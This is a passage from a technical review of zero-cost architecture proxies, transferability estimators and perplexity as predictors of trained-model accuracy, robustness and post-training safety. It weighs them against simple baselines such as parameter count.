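A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 contributes 0.1, because deleting it would raise the loss by roughly 0.1. The original pruning method, by Lee and colleagues, divides each weight's score by the total. The architecture-search version omits this step because otherwise every network would score exactly 1.

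Wang, Zhang and Grosse (2020), in *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow*, object that an untrained network's loss is no better than chance, so there is little reason to preserve it. They prefer to preserve the gradient, which drives the training. Their method, GraSP, estimates how deleting a weight would change the squared length of the gradient. With g for the gradient and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the network's score is

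GraSP = −Σ θ · (Hg)

The Hessian brings in the interactions between weights, which SNIP ignores. Software can compute Hg directly without building the enormous matrix H.

For a whole network, the GraSP total is positive if shrinking all the weights by the same small fraction would increase the gradient's norm. It is unclear why that should indicate a good architecture. GraSP pruning removes the weights with high scores, yet in several tests by Abdelfattah and colleagues, networks with higher totals tended to be more accurate. Abdelfattah and colleagues rely on the tests and don't try to explain precisely why each proxy works.

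### SynFlow and the number of parameters

SNIP and GraSP can both delete an entire layer when pruning is heavy, which leaves a network that can't be trained. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, trace this to a conservation law. In a simple network without biases, scores of the form "weight times gradient" add up to the same total in every layer. Weights in a large layer therefore get low scores on average, and pruning removes them first. SynFlow avoids the problem by recomputing its scores many times as pruning goes on. As a proxy it needs only one computation:

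1. Replace every weight by its absolute value.
2. Feed in an input made up entirely of ones, and add up the outputs to get R.
3. Multiply each weight by the gradient of R with respect to it, and sum over all weights.

For a network with weight matrices W₁ to W_L and no activation functions,

R = 1ᵀ |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| 1

where each 1 stands for a vector of ones. R is the total over all paths from an input to an output, with each path contributing the product of the absolute weights along it. Every layer's scores add up to R, so the SynFlow score of such a network is just R times the number of layers.

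A linear network with one input, two hidden units and one output has four weights. If all four are 0.5, each of the two paths from input to output contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to R, so R is 0.5. The gradient of R with respect to any weight is the value of the other weight on its path, 0.5. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the four products add up to 1.0.

With four hidden units, the network has eight weights. Each still contributes 0.25, so doubling the number of weights doubles the score to 2.0. But the larger network can't compute anything the smaller one can't, since a linear network with one input and one output only multiplies its input by a constant, however many hidden units it has.

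In practice the ratio is different, because common ways of drawing the initial weights make them smaller in wider layers. Suppose weights shrink with the square root of the number of inputs to their unit. Going from two hidden units to four then lowers the second layer's weights from 0.5 to 0.35, while the first layer's stay at 0.5 because each hidden unit still has one input. The score rises from 1.0 to 1.41. In deeper networks these increases multiply across layers. With eleven layers of weights, doubling the width of every hidden layer typically raises the score about 32-fold, while the parameter count roughly quadruples. The wider network still ranks first on both measures. *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), citing earlier work, describes SynFlow as "essentially a smooth parameter counter".

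### NASWOT and ZiCo

NASWOT, a proxy from Mellor and colleagues, uses no gradients. It applies to networks built from rectified linear units, which leave positive values unchanged and turn negative values into zero. For each image in a batch, the researcher records a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. If two images produce nearly the same code, the network treats them almost identically, and learning to separate them will be harder.

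Let N be the number of units and d(i,j) the number of positions in which the codes of images i and j differ. The kernel matrix K has entries N − d(i,j), and the score is the logarithm of its determinant:

NASWOT = log |K|

With two images and four units, the determinant is 4² − (4 − d)². If the codes differ in one position, it is 16 − 9 = 7 and the score is 1.95. If they differ in three positions, it is 16 − 1 = 15 and the score is 2.71. Identical codes give a determinant of zero and a score of minus infinity.

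This score also depends on the network's size. If a network has twice as many units and the codes differ in the same proportion of positions, every entry of K doubles, which adds 128 × log 2, or about 89, to the score for a batch of 128 images. Mellor and colleagues plotted scores of NAS-Bench-201 networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and most were between 1,300 and 1,700.

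ZiCo measures how consistent gradients are from batch to batch. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ZiCo*, compute each weight's gradient g on two labelled batches, divide the mean of its absolute value by the standard deviation, and combine the ratios:

ZiCo = Σ_l log Σ_w [ mean(|g_w|) / sd(|g_w|) ]

The inner sum runs over the weights in a layer and the outer sum over the layers. A weight with gradients of 3 and 1 has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives a ratio of 2. If the gradients are 2.1 and 1.9, the mean is the same but the ratio is 20. The paper supports the idea with proofs for linear regression and for a network with one trained layer. In both, training is faster when gradients are large on average and vary little. Low variation is also linked to a flatter loss, which many researchers associate with better performance on new data.

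The regression proof concerns the average of the signed gradients, whereas the formula takes absolute values first. A weight with gradients of 2.1 and −1.9 therefore also gets a ratio of 20, even though the two batches would push it in opposite directions. GradSign, another proxy described in *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (Li, Hoang and colleagues, 2023), handles this case better because it adds up the signs of each weight's gradients over the examples in a batch, so opposite pushes cancel.

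| Proxy | What it measures | Data | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Size of the loss gradient | One batch | Yes |
| SNIP | Effect on the loss of deleting each weight | One batch | Yes |
| GraSP | Effect on the gradient of deleting each weight | One batch | Yes |
| SynFlow | Total flow through absolute weights | None | No |
| NASWOT | Differences between activation codes | One batch | No |
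| ZiCo | Consistency of gradients across batches | Two batches | Yes |

The labels in the table are the correct classes of the images. None of the six proxies requires the accuracy of any trained network, which takes a lot of compute to obtain.

### How a search uses the scores

The most direct use is to rank a pool of architectures. Mellor and colleagues draw architectures at random, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. With 100 architectures from NAS-Bench-201, this took 30 seconds on one GPU. Abdelfattah and colleagues instead train the networks from highest score to lowest until one reaches the accuracy they want. This is safer because a poor first choice adds one training run instead of spoiling the result.

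A proxy can also help choose the starting architectures for a search that later trains some of its candidates. Evolutionary search keeps a population of architectures, trains them, and makes small changes to the best. Mellor and colleagues draw 20 random architectures and start with the ten that score highest. Abdelfattah and colleagues score up to 15,625 architectures. They also use the proxy later in the search, scoring every architecture that differs from the current one by a single change and training only the best. The training results can correct the proxy's mistakes, so even a rather weak proxy can save time.

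A longer warm-up can slow the search. In one of Abdelfattah and colleagues' methods, a controller network proposes architectures and learns from rewards, which are SynFlow scores during the warm-up. After a warm-up with 3,000 scores, the search had to train 64 networks to reach 73% accuracy on a 100-class image set, compared with 137 after a warm-up with 15,625 scores. They suspect that the controller had learned to propose networks with high SynFlow scores instead of accurate ones.

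Third, proxies can serve as inputs to a learned predictor. The researcher trains a modest number of networks and fits a statistical model that predicts their accuracies from several proxies at once. Krishnakumar and colleagues found that adding all 13 of their proxies to such models improved the rank correlation of the predictions by up to 42%. But many proxies provide largely the same information. In *ZAPS*, Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun (2026) found a correlation of 0.996 between the number of parameters and the number of operations on NAS-Bench-201, so they select a less repetitive set of proxies and combine the scores with a description of each architecture's connections. A developer could similarly predict alignability by fitting a predictor to the safety results of models it has already post-trained with the same recipe.

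Yang and colleagues argue that no score taken before training can show how well a network will learn, so they train about 6% of the architectures for a few epochs and use the early results to correct the ranking of all of them. In total, this takes about 1% of the compute needed for full training.

### What carries over to a pretrained language model

Gradients and activations exist in trained networks as well as random ones, so a developer could compute most of these proxies on a base model, using safety data in place of images. SNIP may even make more sense on a base model than on an untrained network, because the base model's loss is already better than chance. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) already uses SNIP to find the parts of an image network that a particular feature depends on. The compute is modest. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a forward and backward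 pass over 1,000 replies of 200 tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations by the rule of thumb for training. This is three times as many as a forward pass alone.

Gradients would also help in preference optimization. Every candidate starts DPO with the same loss, but the initial gradient differs between models. It equals −β/2 times the gradient of log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x). A developer could compute ZiCo on two batches of safety preferences to see whether they would change a model's weights in a consistent way.

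Gradient norms are harder to interpret for base models than for randomly initialized networks. Untrained classifiers all start at about the same loss, so their gradient norms are roughly comparable, but base models start safety tuning at different losses. A model whose pretraining text contained many refusals may have a small gradient because it has little left to learn, while a model far from refusing may have a large one. A high gradient norm could therefore mean either that the model will learn quickly or that it has a lot left to learn.

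The gradient norm also depends on the scale of the weights, even when that scale doesn't affect the model's answers. For example, multiplying the value weights of a transformer's attention layer by ten and dividing its output weights by ten changes the gradient norm but not the answers. The SNIP score stays the same because each weight's gradient scales inversely with the weight, and the ratios in ZiCo don't change either.

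NASWOT would need more adaptation. Many language models use smooth activation functions, so the developer would have to choose a cut-off to turn activations into ones and zeros. The score is also higher when a network gives every input a different code. For safety, a harmful request and its jailbreak version should instead get similar codes, and both should differ from the codes for harmless requests. Comparing codes within and between those groups would fit this aim better, but that amounts to a class-separation score like the H-score or GBC. NASWOT may also be insensitive to what a model has learned. When Mellor and colleagues tracked ten networks through training, the scores rose in the first few epochs and then stayed almost constant, and the ranking changed little.

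SynFlow scores computed on pretrained weights would differ between models, but they have no connection with safety. The calculation uses no text and ignores the signs of the weights, so reversing every sign in one layer would ruin the model without changing its score.

A score based only on architecture can't predict differences in alignability between candidates that share an architecture. Two checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights) with the same architecture have the same parameter count, and if their weights were replaced with random numbers, they would also have the same SynFlow or NASWOT score, apart from noise. Such candidates can still differ greatly in safety, as the 75 models that Chang and colleagues post-trained did.

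## How reliable have these two kinds of score proved?

Researchers have tested both kinds of score mainly on image models, because thousands of trained image networks with known accuracies are publicly available. The scores usually predict accuracy better than chance, but the best score in one test can be among the worst in the next, and many predict accuracy less well than the number of parameters does.

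### The best estimator changes with the test

By 2022, papers had reported contradictory rankings of transferability estimators. LEEP beat NCE in the paper that introduced LEEP but lost to it in the paper that introduced LogME. LogME beat LEEP in that same paper but lost to it in the GBC paper.

Agostinelli and colleagues looked for the cause by varying three parts of the test: the pool of candidate models, the target dataset, and the measure of agreement between scores and fine-tuned accuracy. They built 715,000 combinations, while no earlier paper had many more than 500. This took far fewer training runs, because they could reuse each fine-tuned model in many pools. For one group of experiments, they trained 17 copies of a network to label every pixel of an image, each on a different dataset, and fine-tuned each copy on the other 16 datasets. Those 272 fine-tuning runs gave 16 candidates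 for every target. Taking every possible pool of 11 candidates gave 4,368 pools per target, or about 297,000 experiments with 17 targets and four measures. The other 418,000 experiments used 19 image-classification architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet, with nine targets and every possible pool of 14.

GBC consistently predicted accuracy better than the H-score on CityScapes, a dataset of street scenes, whichever pool was used. The H-score consistently did better on ADE20k, which covers a wider range of scenes. A paper that tested only one of these datasets would have found a clear winner that the other dataset contradicts.

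Agostinelli et al. measured this instability using pairs of experiments that differed in only one part. They ranked five estimators by quality in each and computed the Kendall correlation between the two rankings.

| What differs between the two experiments | Pixel labelling | Image classification |
|---|---|---|
| Target dataset | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Measure of agreement | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Pool of candidates | 0.60 | 0.80 |

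A Kendall correlation of 0.23 means that, of two estimators, the same one is better on both target datasets only about 62% of the time. The figures for model pools probably overstate agreement, because any two pools of 11 drawn from the same 16 candidates share at least six models. Estimator rankings from two papers with unrelated pools would likely agree less.

LogME was the best estimator in 56% of the pixel-labelling experiments. NLEEP, a version of LEEP that replaces the model's source classes with clusters of its features, was best in 4%, the lowest share of any estimator. In image classification, NLEEP was best in 73% of experiments and LogME in 17%, but the result depends on the measure. NLEEP was best in at least 80% of the classification experiments by each of Pearson, Kendall and weighted Kendall correlation. By the accuracy of the top-scoring model relative to the best available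 one, LogME was best in 53% and NLEEP in 30%. That measure is the closest of the four to regret, so a developer who wants a single model should prefer LogME for image classification, even though most of the correlations favour NLEEP.

These win rates only rank the estimators against each other, so even the best one may have predicted poorly. The study also lacks a parameter-count baseline. Parameter count could not have separated the pixel-labelling candidates, which all had the same architecture, but it would have been an informative comparison for the 19 classification architectures, which differ in size.

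The study does include another trivial baseline, for tests like those in the LEEP paper, which transfer one model to many target tasks. Agostinelli and colleagues built 100 such tasks from each of four datasets, using between 2% and 100% of the classes, and ranked the tasks by their number of classes alone. This ranking had an average weighted Kendall correlation of 0.87 with accuracy, compared with 0.90 for GBC, 0.88 for LEEP and −0.78 for LogME. When every task had half the classes, so that the number of classes could not distinguish between tasks, GBC fell to 0.54 and LEEP to 0.42, while LogME rose to 0.46. Much of the apparent success of GBC and LEEP in this kind of test therefore came from differences in the number of classes.

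### Small samples and medical images

A hospital may have only a few hundred labelled images of a condition. In August 2026, Claßen and colleagues examined how much an estimator's ranking of candidate models depends on which images it uses. They tested seven estimators, including LEEP, LogME and the H-score, on eight medical datasets. Each dataset had 12 candidate ResNet-18 models, 11 trained on other medical datasets and one on ImageNet. The researchers computed the estimators on samples of 5, 10, 25, 50 and 75% of each dataset's training images, drawing five samples of each size with the same class proportions.

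The smallest target, a set of breast ultrasound scans, has 546 training images, so a 5% sample contains 27. LogME ranked the model pretrained on blood cells first in four of five such samples and last in the fifth. LEEP ranked it last in all five. LEEP was the most consistent estimator on small samples and the H-score the least, though consistency does not show that LEEP's rankings were correct.

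Claßen and colleagues fine-tuned all the candidates on the full datasets to find out which rankings were right. They tuned the settings once for accuracy and once for AUROC, which in a two-class task is the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Medical researchers often prefer AUROC because a model can get high accuracy on a rare disease by never diagnosing it. None of the seven estimators produced rankings that closely matched the fine-tuning results on either measure for any of the eight targets, even when using all the training images.

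Part of the disagreement arises because the outcome rankings themselves vary with the metric and the fine-tuning data. On the breast scans, a model pretrained on images of colon tissue came second by accuracy and eleventh by AUROC. The test set has only 156 images. The most accurate model got 138 right and four others, including the colon model, tied for second with 134, a gap that chance could easily produce. The blood-cell model came third by AUROC after fine-tuning on all the breast scans, but sixth and tenth after fine-tuning on two different 5% samples. No estimator could match all three rankings. On the blood-cell target, the order hardly matters because every candidate had an AUROC between 0.997 and 0.999, so even the worst choice would lower AUROC by only about 0.002.

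Some estimators fail completely on small samples, as Ibrahim et al. had already shown for the H-score. Another estimator, SFDA, computes the combination of features that best separates the classes. Claßen et al. explain that when there are more features than images per class, SFDA can put every image of a class at the same point. In some of their tests, SFDA gave all 12 candidates the same score.

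The parameter-count baseline can't rank 12 models with the same architecture, but the amount of pretraining data can. ImageNet has nearly eight times as many training images as the largest medical dataset. According to the accuracies Claßen and colleagues list, always choosing the ImageNet model would have given a developer the most accurate model on four of the eight targets after fine-tuning on all the data. With the two 5% samples, it would have done so on six targets for one sample and five for the other. Choosing at random would pick the most accurate model on fewer than one of the eight targets on average.

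### Zero-cost proxies against the parameter count

Krishnakumar and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of zero-cost proxies, testing 13 of them on 28 combinations of search space and task. Two of the 13 are simple baselines, the number of parameters and FLOPs (the number of arithmetic operations in one pass through the network). For each combination, they computed the Spearman correlation between each proxy's scores and the accuracy of the trained networks, usually for 1,000 random architectures.

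NASWOT and FLOPs had the highest correlations overall. SNIP and GraSP did well on NAS-Bench-201, but elsewhere they did worse on average than parameter count and FLOPs. In one search space, all the proxies did poorly when the networks' task was reconstructing images or estimating the layout of a room. Krishnakumar and colleagues also tried 100 architectures from FBNet, a search space that has produced leading practical networks. FLOPs had the highest correlation there, at 0.65, followed by SNIP at 0.51 and SynFlow at 0.50. GraSP's correlation was −0.26, so the networks it scored higher tended to be less accurate.

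Yang and colleagues (September 2026) compared newer proxies with older ones, recomputing most of the scores under one protocol. The table gives Spearman correlations for the parameter count and the six proxies from the previous section. In NAS-Bench-201 and NAS-Bench-101, the architectures differ in their operations and connections. TransNAS-Bench-101 covers several visual tasks. In the NATS-Bench size space, the networks differ only in the widths of their layers.

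| Score | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-101 | TransNAS-Bench-101 | NATS-Bench size space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Gradient norm | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| SNIP | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| GraSP | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| SynFlow | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| NASWOT | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| ZiCo | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

Five of the six proxies do worse than the parameter count in at least one search space. ZiCo beats it in all four, as its developers said it would. Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no single proxy robustly beats the parameter count. Their averages don't quite support this. However, ZiCo's lead is small in the size space, and for TransNAS-Bench-101 they took the parameter-count figure from Krishnakumar and colleagues instead of recomputing it.

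However, ZiCo's better ranking didn't lead to better choices than parameter count did. Yang and colleagues drew 3,000 networks from NAS-Bench-201 and took the one with the highest ZiCo score, repeating this five times for each of three image sets. These networks had average accuracies of 93.71%, 70.73% and 42.80%. Taking the network with the most parameters gave exactly the same averages, so both methods probably led to the same networks.

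The choice of size measure also matters. FLOPs and parameter count are almost interchangeable on NAS-Bench-201, where Touayouch and colleagues found the correlation of 0.996. In the size space, however, parameter count has a correlation of 0.82 with accuracy, and FLOPs only 0.51. A new proxy could therefore beat "size" there only because its developers compared it with FLOPs instead of parameter count.

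A proxy's correlation with accuracy can also change sign from one search space to another. MeCo, a newer proxy, has a correlation of 0.89 on NAS-Bench-201. In the size space its correlation is just as strong but negative, and Yang et al. report the absolute value with a footnote. A developer who trusted the first result and picked the width with the highest MeCo score would probably get one of the worst networks.

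Most of these tests used convolutional networks, while language models are usually transformers. Yang and colleagues also scored 200 vision transformers on seven tasks. Parameter count had an average correlation of 0.45 with accuracy, against 0.40 for L-SWAG, a proxy designed for vision transformers. Only a method that chose its proxies using known accuracies did better, at 0.48. Yang and colleagues also tested recurrent language networks, an older type that reads text one word at a time. The best proxy had a correlation of only 0.31, while the networks' loss after eight epochs of training had a correlation of about 0.92.

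### What happens without the preference for size

Krishnakumar and colleagues examined why so many proxies perform like the parameter count. On NAS-Bench-301, a space of about 10¹⁸ architectures, NASWOT had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the number of parameters. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.47 for the parameter count. NASWOT therefore added very little information beyond the parameter count, which a developer could have looked up.

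Proxies also favour certain operations. One of the 13 is the total length of a network's untrained weight vectors. Convolutions add to this total because they have weights, unlike pooling operations. On NAS-Bench-201, the proxy had a correlation of 0.87 with how far convolutions outnumber pooling operations, while accuracy had a correlation of only 0.36. The proxy therefore favoured convolutions much more than their benefit justified.

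The researchers tried to remove such biases by dividing each score by b + C, where b is the property the score is biased towards, such as the number of active operations, and C is a constant. They chose C in several ways, such as bringing the score's correlation with b as close to zero as possible. Another way was to maximise the score's correlation with accuracy, which requires knowing the accuracies.

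| Score and test | Property | Original correlation with accuracy | Preference removed | Best C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight length, NAS-Bench-201 | Convolutions over pooling | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| NASWOT, NAS-Bench-301 | Convolutions over pooling | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| SynFlow, NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-100 | Active operations | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| SynFlow, NAS-Bench-201, ImageNet16-120 | Active operations | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
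| FLOPs, NAS-Bench-301 | Skip connections | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.43 |

Removing the preference made all five scores worse, and three of them became almost useless. Convolutions do help accuracy, so a score that favours them is partly right. Dividing by b is a crude correction that can damage the rest of the score, so the losses don't prove that the scores contained no other useful information. But even with the best C, which a developer would not know in advance, the largest gain was 0.03.

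### Do accuracy scores predict robustness?

*An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper, 2023) tested whether an accuracy score can predict how a network behaves under attack, although it is not meant to. This is the nearest precedent for using a capability score to predict safety, because a jailbreak test also measures how a model behaves when someone is trying to make it fail.

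An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes the pixels slightly, so that a person notices nothing but the network gives the wrong answer. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack, and clean accuracy is its ordinary accuracy. Lukasik et al. used an existing dataset with both figures for all 6,466 distinct networks in NAS-Bench-201. In their main tests, an attack could change each colour value by at most 1/255, a single step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They used four attacks:

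- FGSM computes how the loss changes with each pixel and takes one step in the direction that raises it.
- PGD takes 40 smaller steps of this kind.
- APGD takes 100 steps and adjusts their size as it goes.
- Square uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 changes and sees only the network's outputs.

They used the 13 proxies from Krishnakumar and colleagues as predictors, along with two others that researchers had linked to robustness. One of these two measures how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its input, and the other measures how sharply curved its loss is. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 80% of the networks and tested it on the rest, first with all the proxies and then with only the one that the forest had relied on most.

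The table gives R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than predicting the average for every network, and a negative value means they are worse. The first number in each cell is for the single proxy and the second is for all the proxies.

| Outcome | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet16-120 |
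|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.84 / 0.97 | 0.74 / 0.96 | 0.61 / 0.93 |
| Under FGSM | 0.41 / 0.88 | 0.12 / 0.75 | 0.00 / 0.65 |
| Under PGD | −0.31 / 0.65 | 0.09 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.84 |
| Under APGD | 0.00 / 0.66 | 0.28 / 0.73 | 0.64 / 0.87 |
| Under Square | 0.16 / 0.75 | 0.00 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.76 |

On CIFAR-10, a random forest predicted networks' accuracy from a proxy called jacov, which measures how differently an untrained network responds to different images. Jacov explained 84% of the variation in clean accuracy. For accuracy under PGD, an adversarial attack, the predictions were worse than simply using the average, which gave a negative R². A random forest with default settings fits its training examples closely, so an input with little information can easily produce a negative R². The result therefore doesn't mean that high-scoring networks were less robust.

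On ImageNet16-120, the same proxy predicted accuracy under PGD and APGD about as well as it predicted clean accuracy, but it failed on FGSM, the simplest of the four attacks. A proxy's success at predicting clean accuracy therefore did not show which attacks or datasets it would also work for, and a developer could find that out only by attacking trained networks.

Lukasik and colleagues compared each proxy separately with robust accuracy. Simple baselines such as the parameter count were again among the most strongly correlated, along with jacov and NASWOT. The correlations weakened as the attacks went from FGSM to PGD to APGD, most of all on CIFAR-100.

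With all the proxies together, the forest predicted robust accuracy fairly well everywhere, but it needed a lot of data. It learned from about 5,170 networks that had already been trained and attacked. Leaving out the most important proxy made little difference, which suggests that the others contain much of the same information.

Lukasik and colleagues also trained forests to predict clean and robust accuracy together. For CIFAR-10 and PGD, the joint R² was 0.81, which is higher than the 0.65 for robustness alone only because it averages that figure with the 0.97 for clean accuracy. A score for predicting "overall quality" after post-training could similarly look good because it predicts capability well, even if it predicts safety badly.

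The comparison with language models is loose, and in one respect it probably makes prediction look easier than it is. A network can rarely classify an attacked image correctly if it gets the original wrong, so clean accuracy limits robust accuracy and the two are bound to be related. Refusal has no such link to capability, because a model can refuse or comply with every request however capable it is. On the other hand, these networks had no training against attacks, whereas safety tuning trains a model to refuse. This training could make the outcome easier to predict from the recipe, but it could also erase differences that were visible in the base models.

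### When weak scores are still useful

Several weak scores can together make a good predictor if a developer has some trained networks to fit it on. Krishnakumar and colleagues trained a tree-based model on the accuracies of 100 networks from NAS-Bench-201 and used it to rank 1,000 others on CIFAR-100. With only a description of each architecture as input, the model reached a Spearman correlation of 0.64. Adding the 13 proxies raised this to 0.91, and the proxies alone did just as well. Across 19 benchmarks, adding the proxies improved the predictions in 17, made no difference in one and made them slightly worse in another. Some of the improvement must come from size, since parameter count and FLOPs are among the 13 proxies.

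The proxies help because they don't all measure the same thing. Krishnakumar et al. found that each additional proxy reduced the uncertainty about a network's accuracy, but usually only slightly after about four well-chosen ones. The proxies also help less when there are more trained networks. With 1,000 instead of 100, the architecture description alone reached 0.91, and adding the proxies raised that only to 0.96.

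Combining scores without any training results is less reliable. Touayouch and colleagues gave each method 200 training runs and counted how many of the 100 best networks in NAS-Bench-201 it found for CIFAR-10. NASWOT had the highest correlation with accuracy of all 13 proxies, at 0.78, but none of the 100 best were among its top 200. Picking 200 networks at random would find one or two. SynFlow found 22, and a combined ranking from all 13 proxies found none. When they instead used the proxies as inputs to a predictor that learned from each round of training, it found 48 on average, or 52 when it was also given a description of the architecture.

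For language models, the difficulty is getting enough examples. A developer who has post-trained ten models with one recipe can't reliably fit a predictor with 13 inputs to them. Chang and colleagues used 75 models, which is unusually many for safety research but still fewer than the 100 networks in the smaller experiment by Krishnakumar et al.

The other defence is that a score doesn't have to work everywhere. Krishnakumar and colleagues found that proxies behave similarly on benchmarks with the same or similar search spaces, so a developer who keeps to one kind of network can learn which scores to trust. A specialized score is most valuable where size is a poor guide. On NAS-Bench-101, for example, ZiCo's correlation is 0.62, well above the parameter count's 0.40. Size is also a poor guide for a developer comparing base models of equal size from one family, because the parameter count can't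 separate them.

Restricting the candidates can also make them too similar to rank. The vision transformers that Yang and colleagues tested differed by only about two percentage points in accuracy. Their combination of proxies had done very well on NAS-Bench-201, but on ImageNet its correlation with accuracy was 0.002. Parameter count did better, but its correlation was still only 0.23. Scoring such similar candidates has little benefit, since even a bad choice loses little accuracy.

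### How to test a new score

Anyone who proposes a score for alignability should first compare it with model size as a predictor on the same models. If the models differ in size, the researcher should also report how well the score ranks models of similar size, where it can add information that size doesn't provide. If the models are all the same size, another known fact, such as the amount of pretraining data, can serve as the baseline. A small lead over the baseline needs a significance test. Yang and colleagues ran one by repeatedly resampling the networks and recalculating the difference between the two correlations.

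A researcher who has post-trained 16 models can test a score on all 4,368 possible pools of 11 without further training. Because these pools overlap so much, the researcher should also leave out whole model families and check that the score still works on them. If the score uses a sample of prompts, the researcher should recompute it on several samples, as the LogME rankings of the blood-cell model show.

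The target is the most important thing to vary, because changing it reordered the estimators the most in Agostinelli and colleagues' tests. For alignability, the target includes both the post-training recipe and the safety test. Running more safety tests on finished models takes fairly little compute, and the results of Lukasik and colleagues suggest that these tests should include several kinds of attack. Trying a second recipe requires post-training every model again, so researchers will be tempted to skip it.

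Researchers should choose their main correlation measure before they see the results, and report the others too. On NAS-Bench-101, the Pearson correlation between parameter count and accuracy is 0.09 in Krishnakumar and colleagues' data, while the Spearman correlation is 0.40 in Yang and colleagues' data. The two groups may have scored different networks, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole difference. But a researcher who compared a new proxy's Spearman correlation with the Pearson figure for parameter count could report a large improvement where there was none.

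## Can fine-tuning results be forecast from a base language model?

Two studies disagree about whether a base model's perplexity predicts how well it will perform after fine-tuning. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten on average has a perplexity of 10. Developers already track perplexity throughout pretraining, so using it to choose a base model takes almost no extra compute. Larger models trained on more text have lower perplexity and usually perform better after fine-tuning, which is a reason to expect it to be a good predictor. In one study it predicted fine-tuned performance well, and in the other it was less accurate than random guessing. Both studies measured capabilities, such as answering questions correctly, rather than safety.

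### Fifty models of one size

*Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared models that all had one billion parameters, so the parameter-count baseline could do no better than chance. The researchers took one model and continued its pretraining for 100 billion tokens in 50 different ways. The variants differed in learning rate (the size of each update to the weights), in the mix and filtering of the text, and in the training objective. Some learned to predict the next token, some to fill in short hidden stretches of text (span corruption), and others to do a mixture of such tasks.

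Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned every variant on three groups of tasks: commonsense reasoning, answering questions using a retrieved document, and "closed-book" questions, which the model must answer from memory. The 50 variants form 1,225 pairs, and the table gives the percentage of pairs that each score ranked correctly.

| Score before fine-tuning | Commonsense | Document questions | Closed-book |
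|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 33.2 | 38.0 | 35.4 |
| Perplexity on hidden stretches of text | 70.3 | 62.2 | 60.9 |
| Few-shot commonsense | 57.3 | 56.9 | 52.5 |
| Few-shot document questions | 69.6 | 76.6 | 70.4 |
| Few-shot closed-book | 43.7 | 44.7 | 46.7 |

Ordinary perplexity did worse than chance on all three. The variant with the worst perplexity of the 50 had the highest commonsense score after fine-tuning, 75.4%. Three variants tied for the best perplexity, and choosing any of them would have given a score of about 70%, at least 4.9 points below the highest. Choosing at random gives a score 3.1 points below the highest on average, and choosing the variant with the best few-shot score on document questions gives one 1.9 points below.

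Few-shot performance on a task did not always predict fine-tuned performance on the same task. On document questions, it was a better predictor than any other measure, but on closed-book questions it was slightly worse than chance.

Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier to combine the five scores. For each pair of variants, it takes both variants' scores, their differences and their products (20 numbers) and predicts which variant will do better. They trained it on pairs from 30 variants, tested it on pairs from the other 20, and repeated this with 20 random splits. Its accuracy was 75% on commonsense, 73% on document questions and 75% on closed-book questions. On the same test pairs, the few-shot document score alone reached 69%, 72% and 68%. They report that their new predictors cut the error rate by over half relative to perplexity, but anyone who knew in advance to prefer the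 *worse* perplexity would already get 62 to 67% of pairs right.

Accuracy varied widely around these averages, depending on how far apart the two variants were after fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues sorted the pairs into five equal groups by this gap. The classifier and the few-shot document score were near chance for the closest fifth and right about 90% of the time for the most distant fifth. Picking the worse of two nearly equal variants does little harm, so a developer loses less than an error rate of 25% suggests. Perplexity, by contrast, was wrong most often when the gap was largest.

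A developer can also use the classifier to make a shortlist. Zeng and colleagues ranked the variants by their number of predicted wins. The variant that was actually best fell within the top seven for commonsense and document questions and within the top eight for closed-book questions. If each list held the 20 variants kept out of the classifier's training, fine-tuning only the shortlist would save about 60% of the runs and still find the best one.

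The published data have a few flaws. Two pairs of variants have identical results in every column, and one variant has a closed-book score of 0.15, which looks like an error because all the others score between 34.9 and 39.1. These flaws affect too few pairs of variants to explain the perplexity result.

### Sixty-one models of many sizes

Public benchmarks often rank language models differently, even when they are meant to test the same skill, partly because only some models were trained on material resembling a given benchmark. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) give every model the same preparation by fine-tuning it on a benchmark's training examples before testing it.

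The experiment covered 61 models from six families, ranging from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks, for a total of 1,464 combinations. For each combination, the researchers ran LoRA fine-tuning at three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation data.

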